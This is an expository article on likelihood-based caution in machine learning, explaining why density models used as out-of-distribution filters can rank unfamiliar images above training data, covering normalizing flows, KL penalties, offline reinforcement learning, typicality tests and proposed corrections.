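# When familiar inputs are not safe: the limits of likelihood-based caution in learned systems

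## Why keep a learned system close to its training data?

To train a machine-learning system, engineers collect examples, such as labelled photographs or recordings of human drivers, and a training procedure adjusts the system until its outputs fit them. The *training distribution* is the probability distribution from which the examples came. Engineers can estimate how often the system errs on this distribution by testing it on fresh examples, but they cannot assume the estimate holds for other kinds of input. They therefore often use *likelihood-based caution*, which is any rule that blocks or penalises inputs, states or actions with low likelihood under the training data.

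The main reason for adopting such rules is that learned models make unpredictable and often confident errors on inputs far from their training data. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei and colleagues, 2016), an early research agenda on accidents, gives the example of speech recognisers trained on clean recordings, which perform very poorly on noisy speech but are often highly confident of their wrong answers. It also imagines a cleaning robot that uses harsh materials in an office because they worked on a factory floor, or tries to wash the office pets with soap because its training included no animals. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) explains why a classifier's own confidence gives so little protection. A classifier trained on cats and dogs learns only the features that separate the two. If a picture of an aeroplane happens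 to contain some of those features, the classifier may well label it a cat with near certainty.

Amodei and colleagues wanted a system that meets a new distribution to perform well often, and to detect when it is performing badly so that it can act conservatively or ask a person. Likelihood-based caution is an attempt at this detection. Researchers are still working on the problem. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, a 2025 survey, matches specific causes of distribution shift (a change between the training data and the data in use) with specific safety problems.

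### Scoring how ordinary an input is

The score usually comes from a *density model*, which developers train to estimate the probability per unit of volume at each possible input under the training distribution. This density differs from a probability. Suppose that adult heights in some town have a density of 0.04 per centimetre at 170 cm. The probability that a resident is between 169.5 and 170.5 cm tall is then about 0.04, while the probability of exactly 170 cm is zero. The same density is 4 per metre, which is too large to be a probability. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) make the point for images, explaining that a density gives a probability only when integrated over a region. In high dimensions, density and probability can differ so much that the *typical set*, the region in which nearly all samples fall, excludes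 the points of highest density.

An input's *likelihood* is the value that a density model gives it. Researchers usually report the logarithm of the likelihood, and for images they often convert this to *bits per dimension*, which is the negative logarithm to base 2 divided by the number of values in the picture. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so it has 3,072 dimensions. In *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks*, van den Oord and colleagues (2016) interpret bits per dimension as the number of bits that a compression scheme built on the model would need for each colour value. This interpretation works for densities because developers add uniform noise to the whole-number pixel values. Theis and colleagues (2015) showed in *A note on the evaluation of generative models* that adding this noise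 links the density to an ordinary probability for the original picture.

Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. A model that Nalisnick and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 averaged 3.46 bits per dimension on held-out pictures from the same dataset. That is about 10,600 bits per picture, compared with 24,576 for the raw values at eight bits each. Even a difference of half a bit per dimension changes a picture's likelihood by a factor of 2^1,536.

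The *support* of a distribution is the set of inputs with non-zero probability. An *out-of-distribution (OOD) input* is one drawn from a distribution other than the training distribution. An OOD input can still have high density, while an unusual photograph from the original source can have low density without being OOD. Li and colleagues use this distinction to separate OOD detection from the older task of anomaly detection. A safety engineer would like to recognise a *familiar input*, one of a kind well represented in the training data. The density score is a proxy for that familiarity.

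### Rejecting unlikely inputs

The simplest form of likelihood-based caution pairs the learned system with a density model. If the log-likelihood of an input falls below a threshold, the system gives no answer and a person or a fallback takes over. Nalisnick and colleagues reason that where density is low, the classifier probably saw too few examples to decide reliably.

Engineers were working on this problem by the early 1990s, in industrial and medical monitoring. Training data for fault monitoring may not cover every class of fault, so Smyth (1993), in *Probabilistic Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Systems*, built a density model of the inputs as well as a classifier to make the system robust to the missing classes. Bishop (1994), in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, argued that the difficulty of showing that a trained network would remain reliable in routine use kept neural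 networks out of many industrial applications, and that novel inputs were an important source of error. Bishop's test application was monitoring oil flow in pipelines. Roberts and Tarassenko (1994), in *A Probabilistic Resource Allocating Network for Novelty Detection*, modelled "normal" states as a mixture of bell curves and used a novelty threshold to detect epileptic seizures in a medical record.

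These successes were on small problems. Morningstar, Ham and colleagues (2020) report in *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that Bishop trained the density model on four classes and detected data from a fifth by setting a one-sided threshold on the log-likelihood. The inputs had 16 dimensions. Morningstar and colleagues suspect that the result was a coincidence or depended on that small number, a fair concern given that a thumbnail photograph has 3,072 dimensions.

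Rejection by density differs from the *reject option*, an older method that Bishop (1995) also recommended in *Neural Networks*. With the reject option, a classifier answers only if its largest class probability exceeds a threshold, and a doubtful input, such as a medical image, goes to a human expert. This catches inputs on which the known classes overlap, but not an aeroplane that the classifier confidently labels a cat. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) therefore describes density models as well suited to the separate task of rejecting novel inputs.

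### Keeping an agent to familiar states and actions

The problem is harder when a system acts repeatedly, because its actions affect the situations it meets next. In reinforcement learning, an agent follows a *policy*, a possibly random rule for choosing an action in each state. At each step it receives a *reward*, a number that designers choose to express the task, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. The agent usually learns by trying actions and observing the results. *Offline reinforcement learning* instead uses a fixed set of recorded experience, such as patients' treatment histories, where letting a half-trained policy experiment would be unacceptable.

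*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) uses a result from earlier work on imitation to show how departures from the data compound. Even if every recorded state comes with the correct action, and the learned policy errs with probability ε on states like the recorded ones, the best possible bound on the expected number of mistakes over *H* steps grows as *H*²ε. This is because a single mistake can carry the agent into a state unlike any in the records, where ε no longer applies, and it may then keep erring until the run ends. If a teacher also supplies correct actions for the states that the learner itself reaches, the bound grows only as *H*ε. With ε at 0.001 and 100 steps, the first bound is 10 mistakes and the second is 0.1, leaving aside a constant factor.

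A controller that chooses actions by optimising over a learned model also tends to pick those whose results the model overestimates, and models are most prone to overestimating where they have no data. Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Density Models*, call this model exploitation and warn that it can lead to catastrophic commands. The usual remedy is to allow only pairs of state *s* and action *a* whose density *P*(*s*, *a*) is at least some level *c*. Kang and colleagues' version also looks ahead, so that the agent avoids states from which every continuation is unfamiliar.

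### Penalising departure from a base policy

A softer rule leaves every action open and charges for the unusual ones. Designers start from a *base policy*, usually trained to imitate people, and then train it further to maximise

expected reward − β × KL(new policy ‖ base policy),

where β sets the price. *KL divergence* measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. For distributions *P* and *Q* over a list of outcomes,

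KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*x*) log₂ [*P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*)].

It is not a distance in the everyday sense, because its value depends on which distribution comes first. Let the base policy turn left 99 times in 100 and right once, and let the new policy do each half the time. Then

- KL(new ‖ base) = 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.01) ≈ 2.33 bits
- KL(base ‖ new) = 0.99 log₂(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 log₂(0.01/0.5) ≈ 0.92 bits

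If the base policy had never turned right, KL(new ‖ base) would be infinite and KL(base ‖ new) would be exactly one bit. The penalty above puts the new policy first, so it is large when the new policy does something the base policy almost never does, and fairly small when the new policy stops doing something the base policy often does.

Training a density model also minimises a KL divergence. Nalisnick and colleagues note that maximising the average log-likelihood of the data is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence with the true distribution as its first argument and the model as its second. In that order, the divergence penalises a model heavily for giving little density to inputs that occur, and much less for giving some density to inputs that never occur.

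Amodei and colleagues sketched a precursor to the penalty in their discussion of safe exploration. They suggested building a baseline policy from demonstrations, then limiting how far exploration strays from it. Levine and colleagues add that limiting how much the learned policy differs from the one that produced the data also limits how far the states it visits can drift from those in the data. Quantilizers, which pick at random from the best-scoring portion of a trusted range of actions, are a related method.

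### Ambiguity and conservative concepts

In 2016 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made two related proposals for much more capable systems. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) retell a parable about a network that the US army built to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. It did remarkably well until researchers found that all the Soviet tanks had been photographed in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud, and that the network had learned to detect brightness. Taylor and colleagues wanted a classifier that would notice that its data contained no Soviet tanks on cloudy days and consult the user, a problem they call *inductive ambiguity identification*. One candidate method keeps a set of hypotheses that fit the data and answers only when all of them agree. Efficient versions exist only for simple classes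 of hypothesis, and the useful guarantees require that one of the hypotheses be correct.

The other proposal concerns systems that make things. If a system is shown 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, then asked to make a screwdriver, it may produce an extremely tiny one, because tiny ones are cheap to make and still fall inside the simplest boundary between the two groups. A *conservative concept* would exclude such edge cases. But if the concept is too conservative, the system will accept only the 10,000 originals, which it cannot copy exactly. Taylor and colleagues thought good anomaly detection might help, but left open whether there is any natural notion of a conservative concept. Every likelihood threshold has a similar problem, since one strict enough to exclude all surprises also excludes most useful work.

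### The typicality argument

Each of these rules can be defended by arguing that the system is safe because it is kept to what was common in its training data. This *typicality argument* has four premises.

1. The score measures familiarity.
2. Designers can keep the system where the score is high.
3. What was common in the data was harmless.
4. The system behaves correctly on every familiar input.

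Controlling the score (premise 2) keeps the system in high-scoring situations, and if the score is sound (premise 1), those situations are familiar. In familiar situations the system follows its examples (premise 4), and the actions in those examples did no harm (premise 3). The conclusion depends on all four premises. Suppose the office robot has learned from recordings of human cleaners.

A grey cat is asleep on a grey carpet. Nearly all of the picture is plain carpet, so the density model gives it a high likelihood and the robot starts to scrub. Here the likelihood has failed to measure familiarity. Experiments on image density models directly test whether likelihood measures familiarity, and the theory of an ideal density model addresses whether better training would fix the failure.

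Even with a faultless score, approving each step can fail to keep the robot in familiar territory. The robot can make only movements that the cleaners often made and still end up down a ramp in a loading bay, where no available action resembles anything in the recordings. The same problem arises in reinforcement learning tied to a base model, where the agent is under pressure to find whatever behavior the penalty barely discourages.

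A robot that learned from cleaners could also stay on familiar ground throughout and still prop open the fire doors, because the cleaners always did. No measure of familiarity, however accurate, can detect that a common habit is bad. The evidence on whether common behaviour was harmless comes from driving software that learned from human drivers, language models trained on human text and code, and offline reinforcement learning on recorded data with the wrong reward.

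The premise designers most readily take for granted is that the system behaves correctly on every familiar input. Coffee cups stand on desks in thousands of the recordings, yet the robot still knocks over one in 500. A low average error rate on the training distribution still allows failures on ordinary inputs. Kang and colleagues concede that being in-distribution does not guarantee accuracy, but adopt the condition because it is simple and widely used. Runtime monitors, which check a system in use and flag what they classify as unsafe, test how many of its errors occur on familiar inputs. Adversarial inputs are a harder test of the premise because someone is searching for the inputs on which the system fails.

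A defender of likelihood-based caution can fairly reply that nobody needs certainty, and that a system that avoids unfamiliar inputs is safer than one that doesn't. This weaker claim can still be true when a premise partly fails, depending on how often each premise fails in a given system and how much harm results. Taylor and colleagues had a stricter standard in mind, a guarantee that the system makes "zero significant mistakes" after a certain period, which would require all four premises to hold without exception.

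## Image models that score unfamiliar pictures above their own training data

A density model can serve as a safety filter only if it gives familiar inputs higher likelihoods than unfamiliar ones. In 2018, Nalisnick and colleagues found that image models can do the opposite. Models trained on CIFAR-10 photographs gave higher likelihoods to SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, than to CIFAR-10 itself. Models trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing, likewise gave higher likelihoods to the handwritten digits in MNIST.

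The reversal appeared in three kinds of model that reach a likelihood by different routes. PixelCNN predicts each colour value from the values before it and multiplies the predicted probabilities together. A variational autoencoder encodes a picture as a set of hidden variables and reconstructs it from them, which gives only a lower bound on the likelihood. Glow is a *normalizing flow*, a model that turns a picture into something resembling random noise by reversible steps, and its likelihood is exact. These are Glow's averages in bits per dimension, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood:

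| Pictures scored | Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST | Glow trained on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Its own training pictures | 2.902 | 3.386 |
| Held-out pictures from the same dataset | 2.958 | 3.464 |
| Unfamiliar pictures (MNIST or SVHN) | 1.833 | 2.389 |
| A single flat shade | 0.339 | 0.589 |
| Random pixels | 8.686 | 15.773 |

Glow trained on CIFAR-10 gives the house numbers in SVHN a higher likelihood than held-out CIFAR-10 pictures, by about 3,300 bits per picture. The whole SVHN histogram is shifted toward higher likelihood, so a few odd pictures cannot explain the gap. A filter with a likelihood threshold would reject dogs and lorries before house numbers. The failure occurs in only one direction, since Glow trained on SVHN correctly gave CIFAR-10 the lower likelihood.

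Later researchers usually report such results as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). For a likelihood filter, this is the probability that a random unfamiliar picture scores lower than a random familiar one, so a perfect filter gets 1 and random guessing gets 0.5. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, repeated the tests with Glow and an older flow, RealNVP. Against SVHN, both models scored about 0.06, whether they were trained on CIFAR-10 or on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces. When trained on Fashion-MNIST and tested against MNIST, they scored 0.13 and 0.11. When trained on SVHN and tested against CIFAR-10, both scored above 0.98.

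The clothing result seems to depend more on the set-up. In *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, Kim and Yoon (2026) obtained 0.88 on that pair with a newer flow, ResFlow, after resizing the pictures and copying the grey values into three colour channels. The same kind of flow scored only 0.026 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN.

The problem is not visible in the pictures these models generate. Nalisnick and colleagues judged the samples from their Glow models to be good. Kirichenko and colleagues tested a RealNVP trained on CelebA more directly. They converted faces, house numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs into the flow's internal noise, replaced the part corresponding to a 10 × 10 square in the middle with new noise, and ran the flow backwards. The surroundings came back almost unchanged, and a face appeared in the middle. So a model can give house numbers a higher likelihood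 than faces and still generate faces when sampled. This is possible because samples come from the typical set, which is not necessarily where density is highest.

### How a flow computes a likelihood

A flow needs three steps to score a picture *x*.

1. It applies an invertible function to *x*, producing a vector *z* with exactly as many numbers as the picture.
2. It looks up the density of *z* under a simple distribution, usually a standard Gaussian (a bell curve in every dimension, with its peak at zero).
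3. It corrects for stretching. If the function spreads a small region around *x* over a larger region around *z*, the density at *x* must be higher in proportion.

The stretching factor is the determinant of the matrix of partial derivatives of *z* with respect to *x*, so

log *p*(*x*) = log *p*(*z*) + log |det ∂*z*/∂*x*|.

Training raises the average of this sum over the training pictures. The model generates a picture by drawing *z* from the Gaussian and applying the inverse function to it.

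For a CIFAR-10 picture the matrix has 3,072 rows and columns, and computing its determinant directly would be slow. Glow and RealNVP avoid this with *coupling layers*. A coupling layer divides the values into two groups, *A* and *B*, which may alternate like the squares of a chessboard. It copies *A* unchanged and passes it to a neural network, which outputs a shift *t* and a log-scale *s* for every value in *B*. The layer then computes

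new *B* = (*B* + *t*) × exp(*s*).

The layer is easy to invert because it leaves *A* unchanged. The logarithm of its Jacobian determinant is the sum of the *s* values. Later layers swap the roles of the two groups.

Training therefore favours large values of *s*, but a large *s* also magnifies whatever remains of *B* after the shift, pushing *z* away from the Gaussian's peak. On balance, a large *s* raises the likelihood only where the shift cancels *B* almost exactly, which means the network has predicted the hidden values from the visible ones.

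If a hidden pixel has a value of 0.80 in a range from 0 to 1 and the network predicts 0.78, the remainder is 0.02. Multiplying this by a scale of 50 gives 1, where the Gaussian density is 0.242, and multiplying that density by 50 gives about 12. If the prediction is off by 0.5, the best scale is 2 and the density is about 0.48. The log density is therefore 4.6 bits higher for the better prediction. Since the scale depends only on the visible pixels, the network has to learn where prediction is easy, and it is easiest in flat patches of colour.

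### Why simple pictures score highly

Nalisnick and colleagues first suspected the stretching term. Under Glow trained on CIFAR-10, pictures of house numbers had slightly lower densities in step 2 than the CIFAR-10 photographs, but their stretching terms were high enough to outweigh this. The team then trained a version with the same stretching term for every picture, and house numbers still had higher likelihoods. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glows barely changed the gap. Stopping the training early would not have helped either, since the CIFAR-10 photographs never had higher likelihoods than the house numbers during training.

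For the constant-stretch version they could derive a rough explanation. They expanded the log-likelihood to second order around an average picture and assumed that both datasets share that average, which is nearly true. The difference in mean log-likelihood then depends on how much the pixels vary:

SVHN mean − CIFAR-10 mean ≈ (12.3*a*₁² + 6.5*a*₂² + 14.5*a*₃²) / 2σ².

Here σ² is the variance of the Gaussian, and the *a* terms come from the model's weights for the three colour channels. The numbers 12.3, 6.5 and 14.5 measure how much more CIFAR-10's pixels vary than SVHN's. Because squares cannot be negative, the house numbers get the higher likelihood whatever weights training finds. By the same argument, fading a picture towards grey should raise its likelihood, and it did in tests by Nalisnick and colleagues. They call the approximation crude, and it also leaves out correlations between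 neighbouring pixels, which turned out to matter a great deal.

Kirichenko and colleagues plotted what each coupling layer predicts and found that the layers rely on correlations between neighbouring pixels. A RealNVP trained only on clothing easily filled in the hidden pixels of handwritten digits, because a pixel surrounded by black is almost certainly black. The layers predicted the largest scales in the background and in patches of one colour. Pictures of house numbers have many such patches, as would a picture of a grey cat on a grey carpet.

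Besides using neighbouring pixels, a network can predict parts of an unfamiliar picture by passing information between its layers. Kirichenko and colleagues hid half of the picture at a time from the layers of a network trained on pictures of clothing. The first layer predicted the bottom half poorly, but the second and third reconstructed their hidden halves almost perfectly, even for handwritten digits. The network could not have learned from clothing how to guess the top of a digit from the bottom. Instead, the first layer had encoded information about the top half in the bottom half, and the second layer used it to reconstruct the top. This works on any structured picture.

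Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, measured the simplicity of pictures by their file size after lossless compression. They compared the file sizes of pictures from twelve datasets with the likelihoods from Glow and PixelCNN++, a later version of PixelCNN. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between size and log-likelihood was between −0.90 and −0.96, depending on the model and the compressor. For models trained on Fashion-MNIST, it was between −0.75 and −0.78. PNG file size and Glow's likelihood were about equally bad at detecting house numbers, with AUROCs of 0.077 and 0.083. The researchers also took pictures of pure noise and averaged the pixels over larger and larger blocks, until each picture was a single colour. The likelihood rose as the blocks grew.

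A model can fit its training pictures well and still assign high density to unfamiliar ones. Its density must integrate to one, so it cannot be high everywhere, but the training pictures occupy almost none of the space of possible pictures. Kirichenko and colleagues prove that a model can keep its density on every training picture while moving probability from elsewhere onto any finite set of other pictures. The original and altered models have the same training score, so which one training produces depends on the tendencies of the architecture.

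RealNVP can learn to separate CIFAR-10 from SVHN cleanly, as Kirichenko and colleagues showed by training it to raise the likelihood of the first and lower that of the second. However, CelebA faces still scored about as high as CIFAR-10, so the improvement did not extend to other unfamiliar pictures. Kirichenko and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment that used a large, varied collection of outliers to train PixelCNN, after which CIFAR-10 scored above every other benchmark tested. In the comparison by Serrà and colleagues, that approach has an AUROC of 0.758 against SVHN, which is far better than 0.08 but still weak for two datasets that people can easily tell apart.

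### Correcting the score or the model

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found the problem in DNA sequences. A classifier of bacteria will inevitably receive sequences from species that were unknown when it was trained, and a density model should flag them. Their density model detected such sequences with an AUROC of only 0.626. Its likelihood depended heavily on a sequence's proportion of G and C bases, a background statistic that unrelated bacteria can share.

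Their remedy is a second density model, trained on corrupted copies of the data. Randomly replacing 10 to 20 per cent of the values usually destroyed the informative patterns while keeping the background statistics. The new score is

log *p*(*x*) under the main model − log *p*(*x*) under the background model.

If both models fit the background equally well, its contribution cancels in the ratio. On images, the ratio reached 0.912 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 0.997 for Fashion-MNIST against MNIST. However, the method requires a corruption rate, which Ren and colleagues chose with the help of another OOD dataset. An engineer worried about unforeseen inputs may not have a suitable one, though Ren and colleagues report that simulated OOD data can also work.

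Serrà and colleagues get a similar correction without further training. They subtract a picture's compressed size from its negative log-likelihood, both in bits per dimension, so the compressor serves as the background model. With Glow and a compressor called FLIF, this raised the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 0.083 to 0.950. Against CIFAR-100, a dataset of similar photographs with some overlapping classes, the AUROC was only 0.736 with Glow and 0.535 with PixelCNN++. The choice of compressor can matter a great deal. For Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST and tested on MNIST, the AUROC was 0.997 with FLIF, 0.841 with PNG and 0.493 with JPEG2000.

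Other researchers changed the model. Kirichenko and colleagues put a narrow bottleneck inside the coupling networks to stop them copying local detail. This restored the right order for Fashion-MNIST and MNIST, but SVHN still scored slightly above CelebA. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, blamed the single bell curve in step 2. A continuous function that maps separate clusters of data onto one bell curve must leave bridges of high density between the clusters, so they gave each cluster its own bell curve. With Glow trained only on trousers and trainers, this change raised the negative log-likelihood of MNIST digits from 1,372 to 2,680, making the digits far less likely.

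That experiment covered only two classes of clothing. Kamoi and Kobayashi used small subsets of the data because the full datasets would need many clusters. They also acknowledge that their explanation is incomplete, because a model trained on one class with a single-peaked distribution still had the problem, even though it should have had no separate clusters to connect.

A flow detects unfamiliar pictures much better when it is fitted to features from a network already trained to recognise objects, because that network has separated content from texture. Kirichenko and colleagues fitted RealNVP to 1,792 such features instead of raw pixels. The AUROC for CelebA against SVHN rose from 0.06 to above 0.99, and for CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 0.06 to 0.73.

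The 2026 method of Kim and Yoon also relies on a recognition network, in a less obvious way. It compares a picture's features with those of the training pictures and finds the closest match. It then adds random noise to the picture, more of it when the match is poor, and lets the flow score the result. Flows give noisy pictures low likelihoods, so unfamiliar pictures drop down the ranking. Kim and Yoon call this *semantic proportional entropy manipulation*, because noise increases the entropy, or randomness, of the inputs. They compared it with their own versions of the earlier corrections, all on ResFlow. The table gives AUROCs for five of their ten pairs, with the training set named first:

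| Score | CIFAR-10, SVHN | CelebA, SVHN | CIFAR-10, CelebA | CelebA, CIFAR-10 | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain likelihood | 0.026 | 0.016 | 0.635 | 0.582 | 0.979 |
| Complexity correction | 0.794 | 0.800 | 0.625 | 0.574 | 0.341 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.851 | 0.446 | 0.702 | 0.183 | 0.087 |
| Entropy manipulation | 0.992 | 1.000 | 0.983 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Feature match alone | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.989 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

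The two older corrections fix the well-known failure but do badly on the last pair, where plain likelihood had worked. An engineer who does not know what kind of unfamiliar input will arrive cannot tell whether a correction will help or hurt. Entropy manipulation works on all five pairs, but so does the feature match without any flow. Entropy manipulation even works when the flow receives only the noise and none of the picture, with an AUROC of 0.994 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. In that case, the flow only measures the amount of noise, which the feature match determines.

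Kim and Yoon argue that the flow can help when the feature match is poor, but they do not claim to beat the feature match. To simulate a poor match, they drew match scores at random so that the scores separated the datasets with an AUROC of about 0.76. Adding the flow raised this to between 0.78 and 0.82. But these tests used flows trained on SVHN, whose likelihoods alone already scored at least 0.995 on the same pairs.

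Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, examine the path an input takes from data to noise instead of its final likelihood. A continuous flow moves the input along this path using a velocity that a network computes at each point and time, rather than passing it through separate layers. The log-likelihood is the log-density of the resulting noise plus a correction for the stretching accumulated along the path. Training encourages straight paths, so a crooked one may indicate an unfamiliar input.

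Cao and colleagues tested the idea on speech and have yet to try it on images. They used a text-to-speech model to find mispronounced sounds in recordings of children aged 6 to 11. Likelihood had an AUROC of 0.641 on its own and 0.668 as a relative score between two conditions. A measure of straightness was no better than chance on its own (0.516) but reached 0.738 as a relative score. The best existing method, which builds on speech recognition, scored 0.915.

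### Does the same thing happen in tables of data?

Many safety monitors process rows of measurements rather than photographs. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why the Counterintuitive Phenomenon of Likelihood Rarely Appears in Tabular Anomaly Detection*, tested plain likelihood on all 47 tabular datasets in ADBench, a standard collection for anomaly detection. They trained a simple flow on half of the normal rows in each dataset, then scored the other half together with the anomalies. They ran 13 other detectors on the same task.

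Plain likelihood did best, with an average AUROC of 0.858 against 0.836 for the runner-up. It came first or second on 40 per cent of the datasets and ninth or lower on 6 per cent. Kirichenko and colleagues had earlier obtained AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.88 on two tabular datasets from physics. An engineer who monitors a few dozen sensor readings therefore has reasonable grounds for using a likelihood threshold, although at an average AUROC of 0.858 many anomalies still receive a higher likelihood than some normal rows.

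Kim and colleagues also report that the image failure did not occur on any of the 47 datasets, but their definition of failure is demanding. They count a failure only if most rival detectors beat the likelihood test and every one that does wins by more than a set margin, for which they tried values from 0.3 to 0.6. A case with twelve rivals far ahead and a thirteenth only slightly ahead would not count. They reasonably chose a relative standard because a low AUROC may only mean that the anomalies are hard for any method to find. But a monitor that ranks anomalies above normal rows is unsafe even if its rivals do no better. The averages and rankings are stronger evidence because they do not depend on the definition.

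Their explanation is that tables have fewer dimensions than pictures, and that their columns are less closely related than neighbouring pixels. They tested the effect of dimensions by reducing pictures to fewer statistically independent components. Going from 1,024 components to 30 raised the AUROC for CelebA against SVHN from 0.12 to 0.47, and for CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 0.23 to 0.31. Both figures are still below the 0.5 expected from random guessing, so reducing dimensions alone does not make likelihood a measure of familiarity.

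## What a perfect density model would still get wrong

The true density of the training distribution can be a bad measure of familiarity, even when that distribution is a simple bell curve. So if a density model ranks images of house numbers above its own training photographs, a better density model would fix the ranking only if poor estimation caused it.

### The empty centre of a bell curve

A set of 1,000 independent measurements, each drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, can be treated as one point in 1,000 dimensions. The point's squared distance from the centre is the sum of 1,000 squared values that average 1 each, so the distance is close to √1000, or about 31.6. The standard deviation of the distance is only about 0.7, so nearly all samples lie between 29 and 34 from the centre.

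The log-density at distance *r* is

log *p*(*x*) = −500 log(2π) − *r*²/2.

The last term is zero at the centre and about −500 for a sample. The centre's log-density is therefore about 500 nats higher (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms, equal to about 1.44 bits), so its density is about 10^217 times that of a sample. Any density threshold low enough to accept samples would also accept the centre, although in practice no sample will fall near it.

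Samples rarely fall near the centre because there is so little space there. Halving the distance from the centre, from 31.6 to 15.8, multiplies the density by e^375 but divides the available volume by 2^999, or about e^692. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) illustrate this with a Gaussian centred on a plain grey picture. The grey picture has the highest density, yet no sample looks like it. They saw a parallel in their Fashion-MNIST model, which gave an all-black picture the highest density of any input they tried but never generated one.

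It is debatable whether the centre counts as an anomaly. In *perfect density models*, a commentary on this literature, appliedAI TransferLab points out that a small ball around the centre is more probable than a ball of the same size anywhere in the shell. The centre is anomalous only if one compares points by their distance from it, but an engineer worried about blank frames from a broken camera has good reason to compare them that way.

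### Testing whether an input is typical

The *entropy* *H* of a distribution is the average of −log *p*(*x*) over its samples. For the 1,000-dimensional Gaussian it is about 1,419 nats. The typical set consists of the inputs whose own value is within some tolerance ε of that average:

|−log *p*(*x*) − *H*| ≤ ε.

For this Gaussian the condition becomes ½|1000 − *r*²| ≤ ε, which describes a shell of radius about 31.6. With ε at 60 nats, the shell runs from about 29.7 to 33.5 and contains more than 99 per cent of samples. *SCOPED* (2025), which applies typicality to single inputs, uses the same shell to explain why likelihood can fail.

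The textbook definition applies to long sequences of independent draws and uses the average of −log *p* over the sequence. A point with 1,000 independent coordinates behaves like such a sequence, but a photograph may not, because its pixels depend on one another. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, know of no guarantee that natural images behave this way.

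Nalisnick and colleagues nevertheless turned the definition into a test for batches of *M* inputs.

1. Average −log *p* over the training pictures to estimate the entropy.
2. Draw many batches of *M* held-out pictures, and record how far each batch's average falls from the estimate. Set the threshold so that 99 per cent of these batches pass.
3. Reject a new batch if its average is further away than the threshold in either direction.

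The test therefore rejects inputs that are either too likely or too unlikely. The table gives the percentage of batches it rejected. ImageNet is a large collection of varied photographs, and NotMNIST contains letters of the alphabet.

| Model and training set | Pictures tested | *M* = 2 | *M* = 10 | *M* = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | Held-out CIFAR-10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42 | 100 | 100 |
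| Glow, Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 14 | 100 | 100 |
| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2 | 20 | 74 |
| PixelCNN, Fashion-MNIST | NotMNIST | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A batch of ten house-number images is easy to reject, but a safety filter usually has to classify one input at a time. Wang and colleagues tested single images with a two-sided likelihood test, using PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10. Switching from the ordinary one-sided test to the two-sided test raised the AUROC against SVHN from 0.16 to 0.69 but lowered it against CelebA from 0.88 to 0.77.

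This approach cannot fix the NotMNIST failure, because the letters and the clothing have nearly identical likelihoods. The same problem arose when Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on CelebA and tested it on CIFAR-10. The average likelihood of the CIFAR-10 photographs was closer to the training average than that of held-out faces, so no threshold could reject the photographs and keep the faces.

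### Why low entropy raises likelihood

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, explain the advantage of simple data with a standard identity. Let *Q* be the distribution of any dataset, with density *q*, and let *m* be the model's density. For each input *y*,

log *m*(*y*) = log *q*(*y*) − log [*q*(*y*) / *m*(*y*)].

Averaged over *Q*, the first term on the right becomes −*H*(*Q*) and the second becomes −KL(*Q* ‖ *m*). So

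average log-likelihood of *Q* = −*H*(*Q*) − KL(*Q* ‖ *m*).

If the model matches the training distribution *P* perfectly, the divergence for the training data is zero and their average is −*H*(*P*). Another dataset then has a higher average whenever

KL(*Q* ‖ *P*) < *H*(*P*) − *H*(*Q*).

Divergence from the training data lowers a dataset's average log-likelihood, but low entropy raises it and can outweigh the divergence. Let the training distribution *P* be a 1,000-dimensional Gaussian, and let *Q* have the same centre and half the spread in every direction. The entropy of *Q* is lower by 1,000 log 2, or 693 nats, while its divergence from *P* is only 318 nats. Samples from *Q* therefore have a log-likelihood 375 nats higher on average than the training data, even under a model that matches *P* exactly.

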